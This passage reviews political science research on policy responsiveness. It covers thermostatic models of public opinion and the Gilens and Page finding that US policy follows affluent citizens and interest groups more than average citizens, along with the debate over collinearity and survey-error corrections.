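Demand for social spending fell through most of the 1970s and rose through the 1980s. Wlezien infers from this that policy reflected public preferences only in part, because politicians who responded only to the public would have quickly closed any gap between the spending people wanted and the spending they got. The study doesn't estimate how far government follows the public.

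### How quickly three governments closed the gap

Soroka and Wlezien estimated both equations for the United States, Britain and Canada, using between 13 and 26 years of data for each. Their results for domestic spending as a whole were:

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in net support per extra billion spent | −0.219 | −2.214 | −0.327 |
| Extra billions spent per point of net support | 1.395 | 0.133 | 0.282 |
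| Share of a gap closed each year | 31% | 29% | 9% |
| Time to close half of it | 2 years | 2 years | 7 years |

The first two rows are in each country's own currency, so they aren't comparable across columns, but multiplying them cancels out the currency. In the United States, one more point of net support led to $1.395 billion more spending the next year, and each additional billion lowered net support by 0.219 points. The product is 0.306, so about 31 percent of the original point disappeared in a year, roughly the pace in the worked example.

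These percentages are imprecise. Soroka and Wlezien don't give a margin of error for the product, but combining the published standard errors, and treating the two estimates as independent, gives a range of about 19 to 42 percent for the United States, 7 to 52 percent for Britain and 0 to 19 percent for Canada. Canada looks slower than the United States, but the comparison between Canada and Britain is much less certain.

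The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of controls. When Soroka and Wlezien left public debt out of their equation for American defence spending, each extra point of net support was associated with $472 million more spending. Including debt cut the figure to $86 million, which was indistinguishable from zero. They prefer to leave debt out because it is closely tied to which party has been in power and because its estimated effect on domestic spending had the wrong sign. Using appropriations instead of actual spending, they found a clear effect of opinion on defence even with debt included. That supports their reading, but anyone who wanted a baseline would have to decide whether to control for debt before comparing two periods.

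Soroka and Wlezien expected political institutions to affect both how the public responds to policy and how policy responds to the public. In a federal country, several governments spend on the same things, so it is harder for people to tell what "the government" is doing. Where a separate legislature can amend the executive's plans, it can correct an executive that goes too far or not far enough, whereas a British or Canadian cabinet with a parliamentary majority faces no such correction.

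The results mostly fit. The British public was the most discerning, reacting to health and education budgets separately. Canadians reacted mainly to overall social spending, with welfare again the exception. American policy followed opinion in every area studied except big cities, and the areas where politicians followed opinion most closely tended to be those where the public reacted to spending. Among individual areas, British governments reliably followed opinion only on defence and health. But they responded to demand for domestic spending as a whole, which suggests that ministers chose for themselves where the extra money went. The three countries also differ in many ways besides federalism and the separation of powers, and Soroka and Wlezien acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

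They also warn against reading *β₃* as proof that politicians respond to the public, since both may be responding to something else.

### When policy moves the wrong way

A positive *β₃* doesn't mean policy is moving in the direction the public wants. McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle (2022), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, compared Britain with the Netherlands, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes and govern in coalitions. They measured policy by non-defence spending as a share of national income, and opinion by an index built from questions about taxes and spending.

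In both countries the public turned against further spending after spending rose, but the governments behaved very differently. When British opinion was neutral, Conservative governments cut spending by 0.89 percentage points of national income a year and Labour governments raised it by 0.63. A shift in opinion of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) to the left added only 0.44 points over four years. A Conservative government would therefore keep cutting until opinion was about two standard deviations left of neutral, roughly where it stood in the 1990s after more than a decade of Conservative rule.

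McGann and colleagues explain why voters let this happen. When opinion moved one standard deviation to the left, Labour's lead over the Conservatives improved by 1.9 percentage points, but a shift of less than 2 points in which party people thought was more competent was enough to cancel that gain. Voters who wanted more spending but didn't trust the other party to run the country could therefore keep re-electing a party that cut spending.

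In the Netherlands, the same shift in opinion raised spending by 0.96 points over four years, about twice as much as in Britain, and the prime minister's party made no reliable difference. Most of the effect came after three years, which McGann and colleagues attribute to slow negotiations between parties, unions and employers. The larger Dutch effect counts against Soroka and Wlezien's later argument that proportional elections make governments less responsive between elections, but a comparison of one country of each type doesn't refute it.

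McGann and colleagues estimate that the British cuts would have been deeper if the public had not wanted more spending, so public opinion had influence even in years when spending moved the other way. A baseline therefore needs to record the direction of policy as well as *β₃*.

### How the public finds out

The thermostat works only if people have some idea of what government is doing. Most people don't read budgets, so for the book *Information and Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien tested whether people could learn this from the news. They describe the method in a Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). They collected coverage from 17 newspapers and six television broadcasters going back to 1980, and used lists of words to find sentences reporting that spending on defence, welfare, health, education or the environment was going up or down.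 For each fiscal year, they subtracted the number of "down" sentences from the number of "up" sentences to measure what a casual follower of the news would have gathered. Software trained on human judgements of the same kind of sentence gave very similar yearly totals.

On defence, welfare and health, news coverage followed the budget and public preferences followed the coverage. This pattern did not hold for education or the environment. People also seemed to react more to what they had heard over several years than to the latest news, which would mean the public adjusts more slowly than the basic thermostat model assumes.

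News coverage could also be moving opinion and budgets on its own. Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, examined how coverage, spending and preferences affected one another on defence, welfare and health, and concluded that coverage mostly reflected spending and preferences. That eases the concern about the model, but the finding is about whether spending was rising or falling. News outlets can report that accurately and still mislead people about what a policy does.

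### Reacting to policy or to the president's party

Atkinson and colleagues explain the usual back-and-forth of public opinion with what they call the implied thermostatic model. In this model, people who don't follow budgets might adjust their opinions to policy almost as well as people who do, just by knowing who is president.

An earlier manuscript by the same researchers shows how much movement this can produce without anyone changing their mind. Coggins and colleagues place everyone on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and suppose that Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of the public is to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both. Under a Democratic president, only the left third wants government to do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third joins them, and the share who want more rises from 33 to 67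 percent. In reality the change is smaller and slower, because some people are content with either party and policy takes time to move.

If this account is right, opinion should move differently on different types of issue, and Atkinson and colleagues distinguish three. On partisan issues, such as taxes and health care, the parties regularly take opposite sides and opinion should move away from the president's party. On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration and national parks, people can't infer policy from the president's party, so opinion may drift or stay put but shouldn't follow changes of president. On cultural shift issues (equality for black Americans, women and gay people), people change their actual views and younger generations replace older ones, so opinion moves in one direction for decades. In Wlezien's terms, a large and lasting change in *P\** outweighs the other influences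 on opinion.

Coggins and colleagues tested this by measuring how far opinion moved away from the president's party in an average year. It moved away on 20 of 21 partisan issues, typically by about half a point a year, and on about half of these the movement was too large to attribute to chance. Opinion moved that way on only four of ten nonpartisan issues, none of them reliably, and the three equality issues showed no reliable reaction to the president's party. But the 21 partisan series overlap, so the result is weaker evidence than 20 successes in 21 independent trials would be. For example, abortion appears both on its own and within a broader series on privacy, and the size, scope and role of government each have a separate series. The researchers also sorted the issues partly by judgement, though they say they did not use the results to do so.

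Crime and space exploration, two of the areas where Wlezien found no reliable feedback, are on the nonpartisan list. Wlezien attributed the lack of feedback to people caring less about these areas. Coggins and colleagues reply that people care a great deal about crime and Social Security, the public pension system, and that opinion on neither responds because the parties usually offer much the same policy. That seems the better explanation for those two issues.

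Soroka answers in the Niskanen Center interview that the president's party is useful information about policy, so reacting to it isn't irrational. Still, people who react to budgets can detect policy moving away from what they want whoever is in charge, whereas if they react to the party label, policy could change a great deal under the same president without affecting demand.

*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) tests the two explanations in one equation and finds that both had an effect. It uses American data on public opinion and budgets for education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Net support for more spending was about 3 points lower under a Democratic president. An extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered it by about 2.4 points in the same year, or 2.1 points after controlling for the president's party, so the party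 label explains only a little of the reaction to spending. Wlezien found no separate party effect in 1995, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues think people have come to rely more on party since then.

In the same study, slightly more than half of the movement in opinion on the four programmes was common to all of them, and only part of that shared movement was thermostatic. The public's reaction to total spending and to the president's party accounted for some of it, but much of the rest came from economic growth, which made people want more spending in several areas at once. Spending on a particular programme again had little effect on demand for that programme, except perhaps for welfare. Education barely fitted the model. A rise in social spending mood can therefore mean that people want more than before, that government is supplying less, or that a Republican has become president.

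Thermostatic feedback extends beyond budgets. *Public opinion and immigration policy across Western Europe (1980–2017)* combines more than 500 series of survey questions from 13 countries and reports that demand for stricter or looser immigration policy responds to changes in that policy.

The model has had more trouble with recent American politics. According to Tesler's article in Good Authority, policy mood was most conservative in 1952 and 1980, both at the end of Democratic administrations, as either version would predict. But the liberal mood that persisted under Joe Biden clearly contradicts the version based on the president's party. Wlezien's version could explain it if the public's preferred level, *P\**, rose while Biden was in office, but a researcher could say the same after any failed prediction, because nobody measures *P\** directly.

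Choosing the stand-in beforehand would make the test stricter, but researchers haven't settled on one for social spending. Wlezien used expectations about the economy in 1995. Soroka and Wlezien used unemployment plus inflation in 2004, and found that when that sum rose, Americans and Britons wanted more domestic spending and Canadians wanted less. Van Hauwaert and colleagues used national income. The choice hardly mattered in Wlezien's original study, where dropping the stand-in only reduced the reaction to social spending from 0.18 to 0.15 points. It matters more in the newest study, because national income and social spending rose almost in step from 1976 to 2019, with a correlation of 0.95, and the estimated effect of each depends on including the other in the equation.

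## The case that policy follows the affluent and organised groups

Research on policy mood and thermostatic feedback relates policy to the opinion of the public as a whole. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), argue that this can make average citizens look influential when they aren't, because richer citizens and organised groups, such as business associations and trade unions, also want things from government. If officials paid attention only to the rich, policy would still follow average opinion on every issue where the rich and everyone else agreed. Average citizens would get much of what they wanted, but only while the rich wanted it too. A study that measures only average opinion can't distinguish this coincidental representation from influence.

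To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each group wanted on many issues, including some on which the groups disagreed. Gilens spent years assembling such data.

### How Gilens built the data set

Gilens and his assistants searched archives of national surveys for questions asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia. They found 1,923 suitable questions from 1981 to 2002. They then dropped questions without a breakdown by income, proposals that needed a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling, and cases where the outcome was partial or unclear. That left 1,779 proposed changes.

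Gilens next estimated support at different incomes. Because surveys grouped respondents into different income brackets, he placed each bracket at the midpoint of the percentiles it covered. If the poorest bracket held 10 percent of respondents and the next held 30 percent, he placed them at the 5th and 25th percentiles. For each question he fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In 2012 these corresponded to household incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and $146,000. He checked the curves on 451 questions that used identical brackets, and the estimates differed from the actual answers by about 2 percentage points on average.

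In this research, "average citizens" are people at the 50th percentile of income and "the affluent" are people at the 90th. People with middling incomes might not have middling opinions, so Gilens and Page compared their opinions with the middle of public opinion. They found that the two almost always coincide, with a correlation of 0.997.

The researchers then used news reports, government data and other records to check whether each change took place within four years of the survey. Gilens explains in *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness*, an early paper from the project, that when a proposal named a figure, they counted the change if the government made at least 80 percent of it. For example, if a survey asked about raising the minimum wage from $5 to $6, a rise to $5.80 would count.

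For organised groups, Gilens started from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. His team recorded whether each group was strongly or somewhat in favour of each proposal, or strongly or somewhat against it. The interest-group index combines these positions:

$$\text{index} = \ln(F_s + 0.5F_w + 1) - \ln(O_s + 0.5O_w + 1)$$

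*F* is the number of groups in favour and *O* the number opposed, with *s* for strongly and *w* for somewhat. A group that only somewhat favours or opposes a proposal counts for half. If three groups strongly favour a proposal, two somewhat favour it and one strongly opposes it, the index is ln(3 + 1 + 1) − ln(1 + 0 + 1), or about 0.92. The index is 0 when the two sides balance or when no group takes a side.

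The logarithm (ln) makes each additional group matter less than the one before. With no opposition, a second strong supporter raises the index by 0.41, but an eleventh raises it by only 0.09. Gilens and Page would have preferred to measure all the money, members and lobbying on each side, as Frank Baumgartner and colleagues had done for 98 issues, but this would have taken about twenty times as much work as that project. In Baumgartner's data, a simple count of powerful groups on each side correlated at 0.73 with the fuller measure, so the index is a reasonable but rough substitute.

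### What happens when income groups disagree

Gilens began with the three income groups. A straight line is a poor fit for the chance that a proposal becomes policy, because it can go below 0 or above 100 percent. He used a logistic regression, which avoids this by working with odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *s* is the share of a group that supports the proposal, *p* is the chance of adoption, and *b*, as before, measures responsiveness. For average citizens, *a* was −0.84 and *b* was 0.37. At 80 percent support, the right-hand side is −0.84 + 0.37 × 1.39, or about −0.33, which corresponds to a 42 percent chance. At 20 percent support, the chance is 21 percent.

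The affluent did only somewhat better on this measure. The chance of adoption rose from 17 to 45 percent as their support went from 20 to 80 percent, and *b* was 0.49. But these figures include the proposals on which the groups agreed, where policy can't follow one group without also following the other. Gilens therefore sorted the proposals by the preference gap, the difference between two groups' levels of support.

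| Preference gap between average citizens and the affluent | *b*, average citizens | *b*, the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 10 points | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| More than 10 points | −0.01 | 0.47 |

As the gap widened, the link between policy and average citizens' support disappeared, while the link with affluent support hardly changed. This is the pattern coincidental representation would produce. However, the last row is based on 322 proposals, and the standard errors of 0.14 for average citizens and 0.18 for the affluent give plausible ranges of roughly −0.29 to 0.27 and 0.11 to 0.83, respectively. Because these ranges overlap, this comparison alone doesn't establish how unequally policy reflected the two groups' views.

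Other comparisons gave similar results. On 192 proposals where people at the 10th and 50th income percentiles largely agreed with each other and disagreed with the affluent, the estimates of *b* were 0.03 for the poor, 0.06 for average citizens and 0.54 for the affluent. Even the preferences of people at the 70th percentile had no clear link to policy when they differed from those of people at the 90th. Gilens had already reported in *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005) that policy bore "virtually no relationship" to the preferences of poor and middle-income Americans when income groups disagreed.

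The affluent were to the right of poorer people on some issues and to the left on others. More than 65 percent of the affluent wanted lower taxes on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), while the poor were evenly split. The affluent were evenly split on whether the law should require that the biological father consent to an abortion or at least be told of it, which more than 65 percent of both poor and average citizens wanted. If policy had reflected the views of all income groups equally, Gilens would expect a higher minimum wage and stricter regulation of companies, but also less foreign aid and more conservative policies on abortion and gay rights.

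Any measure that combines many issues into one left–right scale can make income groups look more alike than they are. If the affluent are more conservative than other people on taxes but more liberal on abortion, the differences partly cancel out. Policy could therefore move with the public's mood, as measured by Stimson's index, even if the affluent won most disagreements on particular issues.

### Testing average citizens, the affluent and groups together

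Gilens and Page estimated how strongly policy adoption was related to each set of preferences, first separately and then with all three in one regression. They rescaled each predictor to run from 0 to 1.

| | Coefficient alone | *R²* alone | Coefficient together | Standardised coefficient together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.049 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
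| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.028 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

*R²* is the share of the variation in outcomes that a regression accounts for. A standardised coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation, so the coefficients of the three predictors can be compared.

Each predictor was clearly related to policy when tested alone. A researcher who had measured only average opinion would have concluded that average citizens were influential. When Gilens and Page included all three predictors in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell almost to zero and the other two barely changed.

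By a rough calculation, coincidental representation could account for nearly all of the correlation between average citizens' support and policy adoption. With a single predictor, *R²* is the square of the correlation, so these figures imply correlations with adoption of about 0.22 for affluent support and 0.18 for average citizens' support. The correlation between the two groups' support was 0.78. If officials had responded only to the affluent, average citizens' support would still have had a correlation of about 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17 with adoption.

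The predicted chances of adoption are easier to interpret. Gilens and Page varied one set of preferences at a time and held the other two at neutral:

- As support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance of adoption rose from 18 to 45 percent.
- When interest groups went from strongly opposed (five groups against and none in favour) to strongly in favour, it rose from 16 to 47 percent.
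- For average citizens, it stayed at about 30 percent whether a tiny minority or a large majority was in favour.

The standard error for both groups is 0.08, so the plausible ranges are about −0.13 to 0.19 for average citizens and 0.60 to 0.92 for the affluent. Taken at face value, this is much stronger evidence of inequality than the 322 proposals with large preference gaps, because the affluent would be three times as influential even at the closest ends of these ranges. But the estimates depend on separating the influence of two groups that usually agree. When Gilens tried this with 754 questions for the early paper, he got a negative coefficient for the poor, which would mean that their support made a policy less likely. He thought this implausible and suspected that errors in the estimates for rich and poor were correlated. The later analyses include a correction for such errors. Enns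 and other critics dispute what these data can show about influence, and Gilens has replied to Enns in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*.

The three sets of preferences together accounted for only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes (*R²* = 0.074). Low figures are common when the outcome is yes or no, and Gilens and Page also attribute this one partly to their imperfect measures of the affluent and of groups. The government did not always do what the affluent wanted, since a proposal that four in five of them supported still failed more often than not when the other preferences were neutral.

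### Business groups and membership groups

Ordinary people could influence policy through interest groups. Few citizens have time to lobby Congress, but they can join a union or an association that does it for them. If most groups worked like this, including the index in the regression would remove some of the public's influence from the estimate, much as controlling for party may have done in Matsusaka's study of legislators.

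That doesn't seem to be a serious problem here, because the index correlated at only 0.04 with average citizens' preferences. The correlation was 0.12 for mass-membership groups and −0.10 for business groups. Unions and AARP, which represents older Americans, tended to want what average citizens wanted, but gun owners' groups tended to want the opposite.

When Gilens and Page gave each type of group its own index, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for membership groups. On the 369 proposals where both types took a position, it was 0.48 for business groups and 0.09 for membership groups, and the 0.09 was indistinguishable from zero. Business groups seem to have more influence mostly because more of them are active. About twice as many business groups as membership groups were active on a typical issue, and business groups opposed each other less than 5 percent of the time.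 After adjusting for the number of groups, Gilens and Page found that a single business group had about as much influence as a single membership group.

The preferences of the affluent and of business were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02, so the two can't be treated as a single elite. Gilens and Page were surprised by the lack of correlation. Their explanation is that affluent individuals tend to want less government spending on almost everything, while companies lobby for the spending that benefits them. Defence contractors, for instance, want more weapons programmes, and hospitals and drug companies want more health care spending. Gilens found that when groups and the affluent disagreed, policy usually stayed as it was.

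### Why popular changes often fail

These data showed a strong status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to leave policy unchanged even when majorities want change. Narrow majorities in favour of a change got it only about 30 percent of the time. For changes with 80 percent support, Gilens and Page's fitted curve predicts adoption about 43 percent of the time. Of the 240 proposals that at least 80 percent of the public supported, 48 percent became policy.

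A rise in support from 40 to 60 percent made little difference to a proposal's chances of adoption, and larger effects appeared only when opinion was already lopsided. If the median voter decided policy, those chances should have jumped once support passed 50 percent.

Gilens and Page attribute much of the bias to the American constitution and the rules of Congress. A bill usually has to get through committees in both chambers, then win a majority in the House and, if opponents use the delaying tactic called the filibuster, a supermajority in the Senate. Each step gives opponents a chance to stop it. Interest groups add to the bias because they oppose change more often than they support it. At least one group took a position on 1,357 of the proposals, and most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55 percent of these cases and favoured it in 36 percent.

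The size of the bias depended on the type of policy. At 80 percent public support, the predicted chance of adoption was 72 percent in foreign policy and national security but 31 percent in social welfare. Gilens explains this gap by noting that presidents can often act abroad without Congress. Unpopular proposals were also more likely to succeed in foreign policy. At 20 percent support, the predicted chance was 33 percent there and 10 percent in social welfare, so the higher adoption rates don't mean that foreign policy was more responsive.

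In the regression, status quo bias lowers the constant *a*. Abolishing the Senate filibuster, for example, might make both popular and unpopular proposals more likely to pass without changing *b*.

The bias toward the status quo is another reason not to measure influence by how often people get their way. In the early paper, only 29 percent of the policy changes covered in surveys from 1992 to 1998 took place. A group that opposed every one of them would have got its way 71 percent of the time without influencing anything.

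### What the study leaves uncertain

Gilens and Page concede that their affluent respondents are "neither very rich nor very elite." National surveys include too few millionaires to study separately. To check whether the affluent are a good stand-in for the very rich, they compared preferences on 13 policy questions in a large 2011 survey. The preferences of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. This evidence is thin because only 76 people in the survey were in the top 2 percent.

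Gilens and Page use the preferences of people around the 90th income percentile as a stand-in for those of the truly rich. They argue that a poor stand-in would make their estimates too low, and that the truly rich probably have even more influence. That follows only if officials respond to the truly rich. Gilens and Page acknowledge that the influence might instead belong to the much more numerous people around the 90th percentile. This would have a quite different political meaning, because a government that responds to the best-off tenth of the population is less narrow than one that responds to a few thousand donors.

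Gilens and Page also accept that average citizens often get the policies they want, because the affluent usually want them too. They therefore see no contradiction between their results and earlier evidence that policy moves with public mood, and dispute only that average citizens caused those policy changes. Their study compares proposals with one another and doesn't track opinion over time. Average citizens and the affluent disagree on issues that include taxes, trade, corporate regulation and abortion, so Gilens and Page don't consider average citizens' losses minor.

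The study partly covers power over the agenda. Pollsters ask about some ideas that Congress never takes up, and Gilens and Page count these as failures but can't separate them from proposals that Congress considered and rejected. The study barely tests the power of elites to shape what other people want. If the affluent or politicians persuade the public, this could help explain why the groups agree so often. Gilens and Page reply that such persuasion can't have inflated their estimate of average citizens' influence by much, since the estimate is close to zero. That reply doesn't apply to their estimate for the affluent, whose opinions politicians may also have shaped.

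### When ordinary citizens do better

In the early paper, Gilens found that the public's preferences mattered more on issues where nearly everyone had an opinion. On questions where fewer than 5 percent of respondents said "don't know", a proposal with 90 percent support was about four and a half times as likely to become policy as one with 10 percent support. On the other questions, it was only about one and a half times as likely.

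Gilens extended the data for his book to study changes in political conditions. In a blog post also titled *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness*, he gives the total as more than 2,000 questions from 1964 to 2006. In presidential election years, policy became more responsive to every income group, and most of all to the poor, although it was still most strongly linked to the preferences of the affluent. This fits rational anticipation. But the gains may not last. Gilens reports in Social Science Space's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 2 of 3)* (2012) that policies from presidential election years were more likely than others to lose funding later.

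Responsiveness also rose when the parties held nearly equal numbers of seats in Congress. Gilens thinks parties in a close contest put aside some of their own commitments to win public support. Gridlock, when the parties block each other's bills, also raised responsiveness because it stopped more unpopular policies than popular ones. Responsiveness is therefore an awkward measure of how well government serves the public, since it can rise while government deals with fewer of the public's concerns.

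Lyndon Johnson's presidency shows how much the choice of method can affect the result. Erikson links the many liberal laws of 1965–68 to the liberal public mood of the preceding years. Gilens looked at specific policies and found low responsiveness to every income group under Johnson. Public health insurance for the old and federal aid to schools were popular, but immigration reform and much of the war on poverty were not. Gilens argues that large Democratic majorities protected Johnson from public pressure. The two findings are compatible if the public wanted government to do more in general but disliked several of the things it did.

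Policy was less responsive to all income groups, even the poor, when Democrats were in control, partly because tax increases were unpopular and tax cuts were popular at every income level. Democrats were still more likely to adopt policies that redistributed money to the poor, such as a higher minimum wage. Responsiveness measures whether people get the policies they say they want, which may differ from the policies that would benefit them most.

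Social welfare was a partial exception to the general pattern. Poor and average citizens had more influence on issues such as Social Security, public health insurance and school vouchers than on other issues. Gilens attributes this to powerful allies, including AARP, teachers' unions and the health care industry, which often wanted the same things for their own reasons. Some of this apparent influence may therefore also be coincidental representation.

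Gilens thinks money is the main reason for the inequality in influence. The affluent vote and volunteer more than the poor, but average citizens are closer to the affluent than to the poor in both. Only donations are concentrated at the top, as influence appears to be. Gilens infers the role of money from this similarity, which is suggestive, but he did not test whether donations changed particular decisions.

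Responsiveness to the affluent rose steadily over the four decades in the extended data, while responsiveness to poor and average citizens did not. Short-term political conditions caused large swings around that trend. In the first years of George W. Bush's presidency, after the disputed election of 2000 and with Congress evenly divided, policy was unusually responsive to all income groups. Responsiveness fell sharply once Republicans had firmer control. A baseline taken from Bush's first two years would have made the next few years look like a collapse in public influence.

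## Whether one group's influence can be told apart from another's

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have almost no influence on policy. To reach that conclusion, they had to separate the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent, even though the two groups seldom disagree. Across Gilens's 1,779 proposals, the two groups' levels of support have a correlation of 0.94. Political scientists have argued since 2015 about whether such data can show whose preferences influence policy.

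An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose researchers have records of 100 proposals:

| The affluent | Average citizens | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 50 | 20 |
| Against | Against | 40 | 8 |
| In favour | Against | 5 | 2 |
| Against | In favour | 5 | 1 |

Proposals pass 40 percent of the time when the affluent favour them and 20 percent of the time when the affluent oppose them, whatever average citizens want. A regression on these data would give the affluent a coefficient of 0.2 and average citizens a coefficient of 0. If one fewer proposal had passed in the third row and one more in the fourth, the regression would instead give average citizens 0.2 and the affluent 0. The 90 proposals on which the groups agree are the same in both versions, so they can't show which group policy follows.

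Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It makes the coefficient estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. If two predictors have a correlation of *r*, a researcher needs 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many cases to estimate their coefficients as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.94, that is 8.6 times as many.

### How the result depends on survey error

Survey errors that affect both groups at once make the groups' influence even harder to tell apart. If a question's wording makes a proposal sound attractive, support rises among affluent and average citizens alike, and the groups look more similar than they are. Before Gilens and Page corrected for this shared error, their regression gave a coefficient of 1.66 for the affluent and −0.93 for average citizens, each with a standard error of 0.24. They attributed the implausible negative coefficient to shared error,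 as Gilens had in his early paper.

To estimate how much error two groups' survey answers share, Gilens used 161 sets of questions that asked about much the same proposal in the same year but in different words. If the groups' answers to the same version are more closely related than their answers to different versions, shared error may explain the difference. He concluded that shared error accounted for 17 percent of the covariance (a measure of how far two groups' support moves together) between average citizens and the affluent. Removing that share reduces the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78.

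A rough calculation shows how much depends on this step. Let *r₁* be the correlation of average citizens' support with adoption, *r₂* that of affluent support, and *r* the correlation between the two groups. The standardised coefficient for average citizens is then:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r \times r_2}{1 - r^2}$$

Gilens and Page's figures imply that *r₁* is about 0.176 and *r₂* about 0.221. Different assumptions about *r* give these results:

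| Assumed correlation between the groups | Average citizens | The affluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (no correction) | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.78 (Gilens's correction) | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The third row matches the published coefficients, even though this calculation leaves out interest groups. The affluent have more estimated influence than average citizens in every row, but the finding that average citizens' influence is almost exactly zero depends on the size of the correction.

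Enns argues that Gilens's correction is too large because it treats every difference between paired questions as shared error. Some of the difference is ordinary sampling error, which in a typical simulation accounted for about 18 percent of the supposed shared error between average citizens and the affluent. Some reflects real differences in opinion between the two proposals. For example, one question asked whether violating people's privacy should be a criminal offence, and its partner asked about penalties that could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower at every income level, probably because people liked it less.

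A smaller correction wouldn't make average citizens look more influential, since the table shows their coefficient turning negative again. Enns concludes instead that the regression can't settle the question. He tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections in a model that included the poor, average citizens and the affluent. In 12 percent of them, the poor or average citizens had a clearly positive coefficient. In 56 percent, there was either that or a clearly negative coefficient of the kind Gilens calls implausible.

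Enns also corrected for random error, using Gilens's estimates of how reliable each measure is. This reversed the result, giving coefficients of 0.98 for average citizens and −0.18 for the affluent. Applying both corrections gave implausible coefficients of −10.02 and 11.14. Enns concedes that the two corrections deal with different kinds of error, so their results aren't strictly comparable. The coefficient for interest groups stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 throughout, because what groups want is nearly unrelated to what either set of citizens wants.

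### Could chance have produced the result?

Omar Bashir, whose work Enns cites, had questioned the regression in 2015. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41 against 0.76 for the affluent, and ran a regression on the data. In more than 20 percent of the trials, the estimated coefficient for average citizens was 0.05 or less, close to the published 0.03.

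Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was faulty. Bashir had converted the outcomes to yes or no after choosing the coefficients, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also kept only those artificial data sets in which each predictor, taken alone, had roughly the same coefficient as in the real data. Among the roughly 5 percent that he kept, the mean coefficient for average citizens was only 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without either step, fewer than 1 percent of the trials gave a result near zero.

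Gilens's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The formula above implies that the joint coefficients are determined by each group's separate correlation with adoption and the correlation between the groups. Keeping only the data sets that match the real one on these correlations therefore almost guarantees similar coefficients.

Gilens also recomputed his standard errors with a bootstrap of 2,000 resamples and got almost exactly the published values. Sampling chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but resampling can't show whether the correction for shared error was right. It also helps little if the proposals aren't separate cases. Bashir counted at least nine questions about NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and each counts in the data as a separate victory for the affluent.

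### How much average citizens lose

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns asked how different policy would be if officials followed average citizens instead of the affluent, without addressing who has influence. He concluded that policy would be nearly the same, even on proposals where the two groups' support differed by more than 10 points.

Two groups can support proposals to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. In one example, 72 percent of average citizens and 60 percent of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. Both groups prefer the school proposal. Under Gilens's estimates for the affluent, school funding has a 34 percent chance of passing if officials follow the affluent and 40 percent if they follow average citizens. For the minimum wage, the chances are 26 and 31 percent.

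In the real data, the two groups' support still had a correlation of 0.68 on the 18 percent of proposals where it differed widely. Enns calculated each proposal's chance of passing if average citizens had the influence that Gilens attributes to the affluent. About two-thirds of these estimates fell within the margin of error of the original predictions, but the margins were wide, so this is weaker evidence of similarity than it may sound.

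Party made much more difference than income. The correlation between the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans was only 0.43, and the two groups differed by more than 10 points on 72 percent of proposals. Between 1999 and 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, *b* was 0.79 for strong Republicans and 0.10 for strong Democrats, and policy would have looked very different if officials had followed strong Democrats.

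Gilens replied that influence and congruence are separate. He also denied that average citizens get enough of what they want to be satisfied. In a set of proposals he selected, the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see changes they strongly favoured become policy. Enns answered that these proposals made up 5.1 percent of the data. If average citizens had done as well on them as the affluent, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of all the proposals, would have been different.

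Twenty outcomes may matter more than you would think from the percentage, because a rise in the minimum wage and a minor bill each count as one outcome.

### Counting the cases where majorities disagree

Collinearity matters less if researchers look only at proposals on which the groups took opposite sides. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, does this with Gilens's data. Majorities of average citizens and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times and average citizens 87 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

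That near tie is misleading because on 107 of the 185 proposals, the affluent wanted a change and average citizens preferred the status quo, which is much easier to defend. Only 60 of the 185 proposed changes took place. If the government had picked those 60 at random, we would expect the affluent to have won about 87 times and average citizens about 98, the reverse of what happened.

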